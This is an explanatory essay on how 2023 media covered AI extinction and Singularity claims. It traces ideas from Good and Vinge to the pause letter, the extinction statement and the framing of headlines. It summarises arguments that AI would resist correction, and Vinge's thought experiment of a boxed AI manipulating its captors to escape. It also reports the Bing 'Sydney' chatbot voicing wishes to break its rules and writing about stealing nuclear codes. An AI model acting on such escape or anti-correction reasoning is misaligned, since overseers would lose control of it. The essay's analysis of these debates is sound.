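# AI extinction and the Singularity in the media of 2023, and the case that the coverage distorted the picture

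## What did "AI extinction" and "the Singularity" mean in 2023?

In 2023 many people first heard from newspapers, broadcasters and social media that artificial intelligence (AI) might end the human race or was nearing a "Singularity". These are different ideas. The extinction claim is that advanced AI could cause the death of all humans. The Singularity is a supposed point after which machine intelligence changes human affairs so fast that people cannot foresee what follows. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and a few AI researchers had discussed both for decades, sometimes in the same texts, before a consumer product brought them into the news.

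The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers set these numbers by having the program predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast collection of text, and adjusting the numbers slightly after each error. Further training on human ratings teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions. Most earlier AI had worked out of sight, inside search engines or spam filters. With ChatGPT, anyone with a browser could get an essay or a piece of computer code by asking in ordinary English. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly more capable model, so people who had only just met the technology also saw how fast it was improving. After that release, "p(doom)", previously insiders' shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, came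 into general use.

GPT-4 could not outdo people at every intellectual task, which is where the older texts begin.

### From an obituary to an intelligence explosion

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. Ulam was paraphrasing, and he does not make clear which of the two men used the word. His sentence gives no date and does not mention thinking machines. Later writers made the remark sound more definite. For example, Eden (2016), in *The Singularity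 Controversy*, a report for policymakers, states that von Neumann "forecasted the arrival" of such a singularity.

The habit of extending a curve until it turns vertical is even older. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a general "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

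What neither Adams nor Ulam supplied was a mechanism. The British mathematician I. J. Good did. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. His argument runs as follows:

1. People build one such "ultraintelligent" machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at it than any person.
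3. People managed to design this machine. A better designer should therefore manage to design something better than it.
4. The successor is a better designer again, and the process repeats.
5. Machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind, in what Good named an "intelligence explosion".

Researchers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. Good's passage is an argument with a missing premise, though an article in Gizmodo called it "a simple and elegant proof". Good writes that this repetition would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion, but that follows only if returns to research effort do not fall too fast. Each round of improvement must make the next round easier by at least as much as the remaining problems get harder.

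Good's five steps don't determine how much or how quickly the machines would improve. In an invented example, a machine scores 100 on a scale of design ability and produces a successor that scores 120. If every later redesign gains half as many points as the one before (10, then 5, then 2.5), the scores never pass 140. If every redesign instead adds 20% to the last score, the twentieth successor scores above 3,800. At one year per redesign, those twenty steps take two decades, and people have time to react. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, because a better designer also works faster, an endless series of them fits into two years. A hard takeoff is the fast case, a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days or months.

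In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) doubts the loop on other grounds. He grants that some programs improve parts of their own machinery. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks. But such systems pursue objectives that people have given them, and he asks what numerical objective could have led anyone to discover calculus or evolution. This is arguably an objection to the starting point more than to the explosion, because a machine that could not form new concepts would not surpass people at every intellectual activity, as the machine Good described would.

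Good did not predict human extinction. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and much of the later literature on AI risk is about that condition.

### Vinge, Kurzweil and two kinds of Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's mechanism with Ulam's word. The earliest use recorded in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* is a short piece that Vinge wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared what would follow to the centre of a black hole. He was worried partly as a novelist, because nobody can write a realistic interstellar future if the world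 is about to become unintelligible. Vinge later distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. Both imagined a future that nobody could know, but Vinge's reason was specifically that technology would produce something smarter than humans.

Ten years later, he set out the full version in a paper for a NASA symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI proper, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier route than AI. He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly after. Thirty years after the symposium was March 2023, the month GPT-4 was released, though Vinge also gave a looser range of 2005 to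 2030. Once the threshold was crossed, he expected the decisive changes to take perhaps a month or two, or a day or two.

Vinge was less certain than this suggests. In the same paper he describes the case of falling returns, in which engineers fail to automate the growing complexity of hardware design, performance curves level off, and the Singularity never comes. He thought people would probably regard that world as a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress. In 2007 he gave a talk on the possibility, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

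The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its most optimistic form, and its best-known dates, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His argument rests on a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that any single technology improves quickly and then levels off, but a new one takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. In the questions and answers published with the book, he expects the hardware and software needed to recreate human intelligence to exist by the end of the 2020s. He calls this "just the precursor" and puts the Singularity itself at 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

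A reporter who mistakes Kurzweil's date for human-level AI for his date for the Singularity is off by about sixteen years. The later date is an odd choice. The research group AI Impacts, in its page *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, finds it unclear why the events he predicts for the early 2030s would not already count as a profound disruption. Kurzweil has kept both dates, though he told the radio programme Science Friday in a later interview that the human-level milestone would probably come early.

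Kurzweil describes people merging with their machines as disease and poverty recede. Vinge, in the darker parts of his account, describes machines replacing people. Eden finds acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful version of the Singularity, but insists that the word covers two nearly opposite scenarios: the emergence of superintelligent machines, usually presented as a threat, and the enhancement of human beings, usually presented as a hope. He complained in 2016 that the popular press confused the two, citing an article in the *Guardian*. The statistician David Donoho has since added a rival "reproducibility singularity", in which the open sharing of research accelerates.

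### The argument for extinction

Klainerman dates the extinction warning to Vinge's 1983 essay, but the lines he quotes from it are about a world beyond human understanding and don't mention anyone dying. The fear of losing control is older. Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas on the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". By the 2000s the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was devoted to the problem. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues give the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

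Proponents of the extinction argument say that companies may build AI systems that outperform people at the things that confer power, such as planning, research, persuasion and engineering. Engineers shape a modern AI system's behaviour through training instead of writing its aims line by line, and the result may differ from what they intended in ways that show only when the system has more freedom to act. Eden reports that nearly all serious writers on the subject reject the robot uprising of the films and see the danger in a system's indifference to humans rather than hatred of them. Proponents argue that a system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to resist correction, because it would do better if it had more resources and nobody switched it off.

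On control, the most obvious reply to the proponents is to lock the machine up. The engineer Eric Drexler held that rules or physical confinement would let people examine a superhuman system's results and use them safely. Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which you are shut in your house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, you could surely devise some "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He argued that strict internal rules would work no better, because they would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Such analogies show that confinement could fail, but not that it must, particularly for systems only somewhat more capable than the people guarding them.

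Short versions of the argument tend to skip the step from losing control of AI to everyone dying. A proponent must add that the system would use up things people need to live, or would remove people as an obstacle. Vinge called extinction "one possibility" and thought it might not be the scariest. He also imagined minds of roughly human ability kept on as components of larger machines, much as people keep animals. Researchers speak of existential risk because of outcomes like these. The term means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which could leave billions of people alive.

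AI could cause extinction without a Singularity. Kurzweil, an optimist, wrote in 2005 that one existential threat was "already here": a terrorist could engineer a virus that was deadly, contagious and slow to show symptoms. An AI system that helped such a person would add to the danger even if it were not superintelligent and never improved itself. People might also hand over power plants, armies and markets to AI systems bit by bit, over decades, until they could not take them back. A Singularity also need not cause extinction. Kurzweil expects people to survive it and be enhanced, and even Vinge allowed for a universe "filled with benevolent gods". Evidence that AI progress is speeding up therefore bears directly on the Singularity, but bears on extinction only with further assumptions about AI systems' goals and who controls them.

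Fisher and Severini make the related complaint that public discussion of existential risk usually assumes AI will transform society, even though the question of whether it will comes logically before the question of whether the transformation will be good or bad.

### Warnings, probabilities and forecasts

People who spoke about AI and extinction in 2023 were making at least three kinds of statement, and different evidence counts against each.

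A warning asserts that something could happen and deserves attention. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the most widely circulated example, a sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It contains no number or date, so humanity's survival to 2026, or to 2100, would not refute it. A critic has to show that the feared mechanism could not work, or that other dangers deserve more attention.

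A probability of AI catastrophe means little unless the reader knows which outcome, period and conditions it covers. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, told the Australian broadcaster ABC News in July 2023: "I got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic." His inputs included an even chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity at scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so he presumably discounted for something else. In April 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% for the deadliest outcomes. Either number could appear in a headline as his probability of "doom".

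A dated forecast gives a time for an event, so it can be proved wrong once that time passes. Vinge made one when he wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Good combined a forecast with a probability when he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that doesn't affect his five steps, which concern what would follow if someone built one.

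People can easily slip from one kind of claim to another. In May 2023, the statement's signatories asked governments to treat reducing a risk as a priority. Less than two weeks later, the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, described scientists and experts as "declaring AI an existential threat to humanity". As Fisher and Severini point out, he presented this as the common view of experts who in fact disagreed deeply.

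### What a frame is

Audiences meet such statements in news stories, and journalists decide what those stories are about. Media researchers call the result a frame, meaning the selection and emphasis that convey what an issue is about, who is to blame and what should be done. Suppose two reporters cover the same one-sentence warning. One leads with the end of humanity, interviews a frightened scientist and closes on calls for a halt to research. The other leads with the companies whose executives signed the warning, interviews a competition lawyer and closes on the case for regulating large firms. Both reports may be accurate in every sentence, but their readers will come away with different problems in mind.

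For this reason, a fact-check alone cannot settle whether coverage distorted the picture. Every report needs a frame because none has room for everything, so choosing one is not in itself a fault. A frame becomes misleading when its emphasis leads readers to believe something the evidence does not support. Images can mislead as effectively as words. Eden objected to the habit of illustrating articles on AI risk with Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg from *Terminator*, which hunts people down on purpose, when the researchers in question were worried about machines that would be indifferent to people.

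## Who carried these stories to the public in 2023?

Newspapers published most of the year's big AI doom stories, and often quoted senior researchers or the heads of AI companies. Social media influencers also played a part. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) blames them for the stories of "AI Doom", which he says they "hawked", and reports that US legislators invited some of them to speak about the coming "End Times".

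### February: a chatbot called Sydney

The first AI story of 2023 to alarm a mass audience did not claim that AI could cause extinction. On 14 February, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, spent two hours typing to the chatbot Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) reports that the chatbot said it wanted to break its rules, called itself Sydney (Microsoft's code name for it), declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

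Early in the transcript, the chatbot wrote that it was content with its rules. Roose then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds repressed desires. The chatbot replied that it didn't know whether it had one. It produced its list of wishes, to be free, powerful and alive, only after Roose asked it to imagine having a shadow self and to be "as unfiltered as possible". It prefaced the list by calling the answer an experiment and "not the real me". After more prompting, it wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, and a safety filter deleted the message.

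Roose was open about most of this. He wrote that he had pushed the chatbot on purpose, that it could talk about destructive acts but not carry them out, and that it was not sentient. He suggested that it might be drawing on science fiction. He still ended with a foreboding that AI "had crossed a threshold", and he worried that such systems would learn to persuade people to do harm. The headlines emphasized the foreboding. The newspaper titled the transcript "I Want to Be Alive", quoting the chatbot but leaving out the request that had produced those words. The front-page headline was "Bing's Chatbot Drew Me In and Creeped Me Out", according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an essay by a critic of the coverage.

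Other outlets passed the story on within days. In *Fortune*, Mollman (2023) opened with Roose's reaction that he was "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened". A week later, in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Mollman (2023) described a chatbot that wanted to escape its search engine and was in love with a journalist, but left out the shadow self. He also reported that a user in India had posted similar replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney on the company's support forum in November 2022, though *Fortune* could not confirm that they were genuine. Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model, and capped the length of conversations. The AI researcher Gary Marcus was angry that Microsoft might have known of the problem for months and released the product anyway.

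McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, suggested reading the exchange as improvised theatre. The episode still made later warnings easier to believe. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a sceptic about AI extinction, thought that talking with chatbots had "added a kind of plausibility" to the idea that AI was human-like, and that this had allowed talk of existential risk to enter the discussion.

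### March and April: a pause letter and a call to shut everything down

GPT-4 came out on 14 March. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly.

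The letter never uses the word "extinction". It gives its reasons as questions. The first two concern propaganda and the automation of jobs, the third asks whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the last asks whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The letter gives no probability for any of these outcomes. Most of its requests, such as independent audits, watermarks on synthetic material and legal liability for harm, would have suited a reader who had never worried about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, said in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market.

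Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, headed the letter's list of signatories. Below them were Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Marcus. Few people at the leading AI laboratories signed, though a few researchers at the AI company DeepMind did. Academics made up much of the published list, but the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* both put Musk in the headline, so many readers first encountered the letter as a celebrity's warning.

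Signatures on the Future of Life Institute's open letter grew from 1,125 in an early report to 27,565 by 5 May, and the institute's *FLI Open Letters* now gives 31,810. Not all the signatories were specialists, and even the institute's selection of prominent names includes a children's author and a retired diplomat. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) nevertheless describes the signatories as "more than 30,000 experts".

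Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little, and he explained why in *TIME* on 29 March. As Business Insider quoted him, he and many other researchers expected that "the most likely result" of building a superhumanly smart AI, under anything like current conditions, was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". This is a strong extinction claim because it calls the outcome likely, though only if somebody builds such a system. He argued in the article that people normally learn from failed attempts, but that a failed first attempt to control a superhuman system would leave nobody alive to learn. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs and governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

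The day after *TIME* published Yudkowsky's argument, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about his line that everyone on Earth would die, and she laughed. Yudkowsky had spent two decades making this case, mostly to readers of internet forums.

In April the investor Ian Hogarth published "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the *Financial Times*. He wrote that such a system could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. In June the British government made him chair of its new taskforce on advanced AI models.

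### May: Hinton, the Senate and 22 words

On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for the work on neural networks that underlies systems like ChatGPT. The headline called him "The Godfather of A.I.". His immediate worries were false images and text flooding the internet, and job losses. He also feared that future systems might threaten humanity. He told the paper that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. The same day, he complained on Twitter that the article implied he had left to criticise Google.

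Hinton presented the loss of control over AI only as a possibility. Newspapers could not easily dismiss him as a crank, because he had helped to found the field and was giving up a senior post at one of its largest employers. He repeated the warning in broadcast interviews, including one on CBS's *60 Minutes* in October.

Two weeks later, on 16 May, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing an AI imitation of his voice reading a text written by ChatGPT. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Montgomery asked the senators to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Altman proposed licences for the most powerful models. Marcus wanted a new agency with the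 power to review systems before release, and complained about unreliable products and irresponsible companies.

Extinction came up only briefly. Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that he had still not named his worst fear. In response, Altman said, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," which newspapers repeated for months. The sentence includes no probability and no mention of anyone dying. The *New York Times* headline was about Altman's call for regulation.

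On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, published what became the standard wording of the extinction claim. Its one-sentence statement called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories on the first day. They included Hinton, Bengio, Altman and the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed.

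Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a list of thirty proposed policies would have diluted the message of the 22-word statement, and that people who disagreed about the exact dangers or remedies could still sign something short. He also described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry figures who had voiced such fears only in private.

Hendrycks explains the choice of the word "extinction" in Heaven's article for *MIT Technology Review*, *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, which Low (2023) reposted as *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*. He thought people would have read different things into "existential risk", the obvious alternative, as they do with the inkblots in a Rorschach test. A signatory might have had an economic collapse in mind. "That's why we went with 'risk of extinction'", he said, although many of those involved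 were also worried about other risks.

Because of this choice, nobody could sign while thinking only of unemployment, but a researcher who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign alongside one who put it at 50%. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war ranks the problem by how much attention it deserves, not by how likely it is.

Headlines described the sentence and its signatories differently. The *Washington Post* wrote that AI posed a risk of extinction "on par with nukes", though the signatories had not quite said the dangers were equal. The *New York Times* credited the warning to "industry leaders", the *Guardian* to "experts", and the technology site Ars Technica to "OpenAI execs". Each description was true of some signatories, who included more than a hundred professors of AI, but "experts" suggests scientists raising an alarm, while the other two suggest companies talking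 about their own products. Roose opened his report with "existential threat" instead of "extinction", although Hendrycks had tried to avoid the broader term. Further down, Roose gave the sceptics a paragraph and noted that researchers who feared large disruptions sometimes did not explain how they would happen.

Sceptical coverage appeared the same day. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) asked why companies kept improving a technology they claimed to fear, and quoted the linguist Emily Bender's view that the warning was a distraction. The magazine's president, Rachel Bronson, had signed the pause letter in March.

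In June *TIME* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover, with the letters A and I picked out in the last word.

### September to November: heads of government

Politicians began to repeat the statement. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared it on Twitter within a day or so and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read its 22 words to the European Parliament in her annual State of the Union address. She attributed them to the developers, academics and experts who had signed, and used them to argue for an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. Later accounts were less precise about whose view it was. A headline that Donoho cites from the *Sunday World*, an Irish newspaper, attributed it to the "EU parliament", while Donoho himself writes that the Commission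 "announced" it.

Sunak had meanwhile invited governments and companies to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Late in September the *Telegraph* reported his fear that Britain had a year to stop AI running out of control. In a speech on 26 October he quoted the extinction statement and spoke of people losing control of AI completely, but placed that among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and said nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. He was quoting the same text as von der Leyen, but he treated the danger as possible rather than likely or certain.

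The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. It refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and covers bias, privacy and disinformation, but it does not mention extinction. Much of the press attention went to Musk, who told reporters at the summit that AI was one of the biggest threats to humanity. Sunak interviewed him on stage in London the following evening.

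On 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and he returned within five days. On 22 November, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters connected the letter to a project called Q*, which was said to solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. Reuters had not seen the letter, and other journalists soon disputed its role in the dismissal. The board had not mentioned a discovery in its public explanation, but many readers now had a second explanation, that the board had acted after a discovery alarmed OpenAI's own researchers.

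### Podcasts, videos and posts

Podcasters discussed the extinction claim for hours, while newspapers gave it a headline and a few paragraphs. On 20 February, in the week after the Sydney story, Yudkowsky appeared on *Bankless*, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency. The hosts had planned to discuss AI as a new technology, but Yudkowsky told them he saw almost no chance of humanity surviving it. They titled the episode "We're All Gonna Die". At the end of March, the day after Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, the computer scientist Lex Fridman released an interview with him of more than three hours. Yudkowsky came closer to calling extinction certain than anyone else with a comparable audience that year. The long format let him set out his reasoning, and Fridman kept asking him to explain how an AI system would escape control.

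Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who ran the Center for Humane Technology, were already known as critics of social media. In March they gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma" to an invited audience in San Francisco, and a recording went onto YouTube a few weeks later. The talk began with a statistic from a survey of AI researchers about the chance of human extinction, which a later section examines, but most of it was about nearer dangers, such as cloned voices, fraud and companies racing to release products. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* treated the move from social media to AI as a change of target by a "cottage industry". A kinder reading is that Harris and Raskin saw the same commercial pressures in both.

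Mo Gawdat fits the word "influencer" best. He had been chief business officer of X, Google's experimental division, and had written popular books about happiness and AI. On 1 June *The Diary of a CEO*, a British interview podcast with a large YouTube following, released what it called an emergency episode with him. Gawdat described AI as a bigger emergency than climate change. His authority came from Google's name, though he had worked there as a business executive and not as a machine-learning researcher.

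Musk had the largest potential audience of any of them. By the end of March he had the most-followed account on Twitter, which he had bought the previous October, with more than 130 million followers. In December 2022 he had posted that ChatGPT was "scary good" and that dangerously strong AI was not far off. In an April interview on Fox News he said that AI could destroy civilisation, and that the probability was small but not trivial. He founded a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023.

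Many people on the same platforms were enthusiastic. Donoho mentions the "AI Breakthrough" threads that followed ChatGPT, which listed the feats of each new model, often with advice on how to profit from it. He thinks these threads also helped spread the Singularity story by hinting that the big laboratories were close to reaching it, and he notes that the companies got free publicity. In the spring of 2023, a Twitter user could read that a new model would replace their lawyer and, a few posts later, that its successors would kill them, with both claims based on the assumption that AI was improving very fast.

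The best-known optimistic text was "Why AI Will Save the World", published on 6 June by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies. He argued that AI would give every child a patient tutor and every scientist a capable assistant. He rejected the extinction claim, saying that software is not alive and has no goals of its own, so it has no reason to kill anyone. This does not address the argument that a system could do harm while pursuing an objective that people gave it. In October he published a longer manifesto, whose rhetoric was about as apocalyptic as that of the people he opposed. He likened slowing AI down to murder, on the grounds that faster progress would prevent deaths.

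Donoho writes that counter-narratives had not spread as widely as the pro-Singularity ones and would not gain the same traction. But they were not hard to find. Their proponents included Andreessen, one of the most prominent investors in the United States. LeCun argued against the extinction claim on Twitter throughout the year, and Heaven quotes him calling such fears "preposterously ridiculous". Heaven's article also includes criticism from Whittaker and from François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, who said existential risk "has always been a good story".

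### How many people did they reach?

There is little evidence of how widely these stories were read. Freethink cites three indications. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called the Sydney article one of the most-read stories in the history of the *New York Times*. Steve Rose, a *Guardian* journalist, wrote in a tweet he later deleted that his feature on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its companion piece on best-case scenarios. Hogarth reported that no other story on the *Financial Times* website drew more readers than his essay on its first day.

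These remarks support the same conclusion, but none of them includes readership figures. They come from authors pleased with a success or, in Scott's case, from an executive whose product was the subject. People are unlikely to post about an article on AI doom that few people read. The Sydney story was also about a chatbot trying to break up a marriage, so its popularity shows little about the public's interest in extinction. Rose's comparison is the most useful of the three because both pieces ran in the same newspaper and had a similar design, but it rests on a single pair of articles.

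Figures for video and social media are harder to interpret. A YouTube view may last thirty seconds of a three-hour interview, and the people who watched Yudkowsky on *Bankless* may well be the same people who watched him with Fridman. A follower count measures only the potential audience. Twitter also ended free access to its data in the first half of 2023, which made it harder for academics to measure what spread there during those months.

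### Donoho's influencers

Researchers, company heads and politicians dominated the events that Donoho lists as decisive: the pause letter, the Senate hearing, the Commission's use of the extinction sentence, and Sunak's warning and summit. That fits poorly with his talk of influencers. He also conflates two of the documents. His footnote for the pause letter cites a *Guardian* report of 30 May about the extinction statement, which did not ask for a pause.

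His account of the hearing is the weakest part. He describes the witnesses as corporate representatives of OpenAI and IBM and "a social media 'AI Risk' personality". The third witness was Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had founded a machine-learning company and had for years been among the best-known critics of exaggerated claims about AI. He did write a popular newsletter and post constantly, and he had signed the pause letter. But in 2022 he had published an essay arguing that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and he complained to the senators that current systems were unreliable, which is close to the opposite of believing that superintelligence is approaching.

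The same subcommittee heard more about catastrophic risk on 25 July from Bengio and Russell, two of the most cited academics in the field, and Amodei, the head of a leading AI company. The word "influencer" is easier to defend for a closed forum for senators in September, where the guests included Harris and Musk.

Heaven points out that those warning of existential risk in the mid-2010s included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the astronomer Martin Rees and Musk, none of them an AI expert. In 2023 the warnings came from people who had built the technology. They could still be wrong, since an expert on neural networks is not automatically an expert on the future of humanity, and company heads had commercial interests. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* argues that frightening talk was part of OpenAI's marketing. But an editor in May 2023 had better reasons to run the story than a viral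 post.

Donoho's account of where the ideas came from is better supported. He traces the Singularity reading of events to Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, who had spent years preparing the public for it. Some of the people involved agree. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, claimed in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced leaders at four or more of the five biggest AI companies. Freethink quotes the claim as a boast, and Habryka had an interest in making it, but it fits the record fairly well. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, posted on LessWrong in its early days and has credited Yudkowsky with drawing him to the subject. An internet subculture developed much of the argument, and by 2023 some of its readers were running laboratories and could readily reach reporters.

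Organised social media campaigns seem to have become more important after 2023. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint — AI doomsday projections* (2026) describes an effort to seed the internet with content about AI's dangers, and a wave of viral videos that could trouble the industry's political fundraising groups. Donoho's phrase about influencers who hawk doom describes that campaign better than it describes the spring of 2023, when the extinction claim reached most newspaper readers under the names of Hinton, Bengio and Altman.

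## How did news outlets frame AI risk, and how much of the coverage concerned extinction?

Extinction took up a small part of what news outlets published about AI in 2023. Researchers who measured the coverage mostly looked for danger of any kind, so any figure for extinction is an estimate. Their data suggest that in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, about 3% of the sentences about AI on popular news sites concerned a danger to humanity. Vaguer worries, fraud and job losses together took up more space, and much of the coverage had nothing to do with danger. But AI coverage grew so quickly that readers still saw far more stories about the end of humanity than they had a year earlier.

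### "Existential risk" in the British press before 2023

For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the newspaper database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned AI and used the phrase "existential risk". She found about 200 in British papers since 2007, or roughly one a month. The same search of all English-language news found more than 2,000, with a clear increase from around 2017.

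The people quoted changed over the years. Kurzweil appeared in 2007, in an article about a BBC series on the future, but not again in Nerlich's sample. From 2012 reporters went to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had just helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies. Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote for the *Independent* in 2014, prompted by the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, and Musk became a regular from 2015. Nerlich noticed few dissenters. One, the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, pointed out in the *Guardian* that Ebola wreaks havoc without any intelligence, and that simple programs running on a large scale might do the same.

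When Hinton left Google in May 2023, British reporters already had a vocabulary for the story, including a well-worn comparison with the atomic bomb. Nerlich's count is a rough guide to how often they had used this vocabulary. Her search missed articles that mentioned "extinction" or "the end of humanity" without the philosophers' phrase, and her blog post relied on her own reading of the results rather than systematic coding.

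### Popular news sites before and after ChatGPT

The most detailed count comes from Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, the *Daily Mail*, Fox News, *Forbes* and *The Times of India*. The articles date from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch. They report in the abstract that media attention rose tenfold, but the monthly averages in the paper rose a little over sixfold, from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it.

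Earlier researchers had mostly found coverage of AI to be favourable. To see whether this changed, Ryazanov and colleagues studied "semantic frames", a linguistic term with a narrower meaning than the media frame described earlier. A semantic frame is the kind of situation a word brings to mind, including the roles people and things play in it. The verb "warn", for example, evokes the Warning frame, which has a speaker and a topic. The researchers used a program to label the frames in all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and picked out 19 frames connected with danger, such as Warning, Weapon, Theft and Killing. The share of articles containing at least one of these 19 rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it. The Warning frame tripled as a share of all frames.

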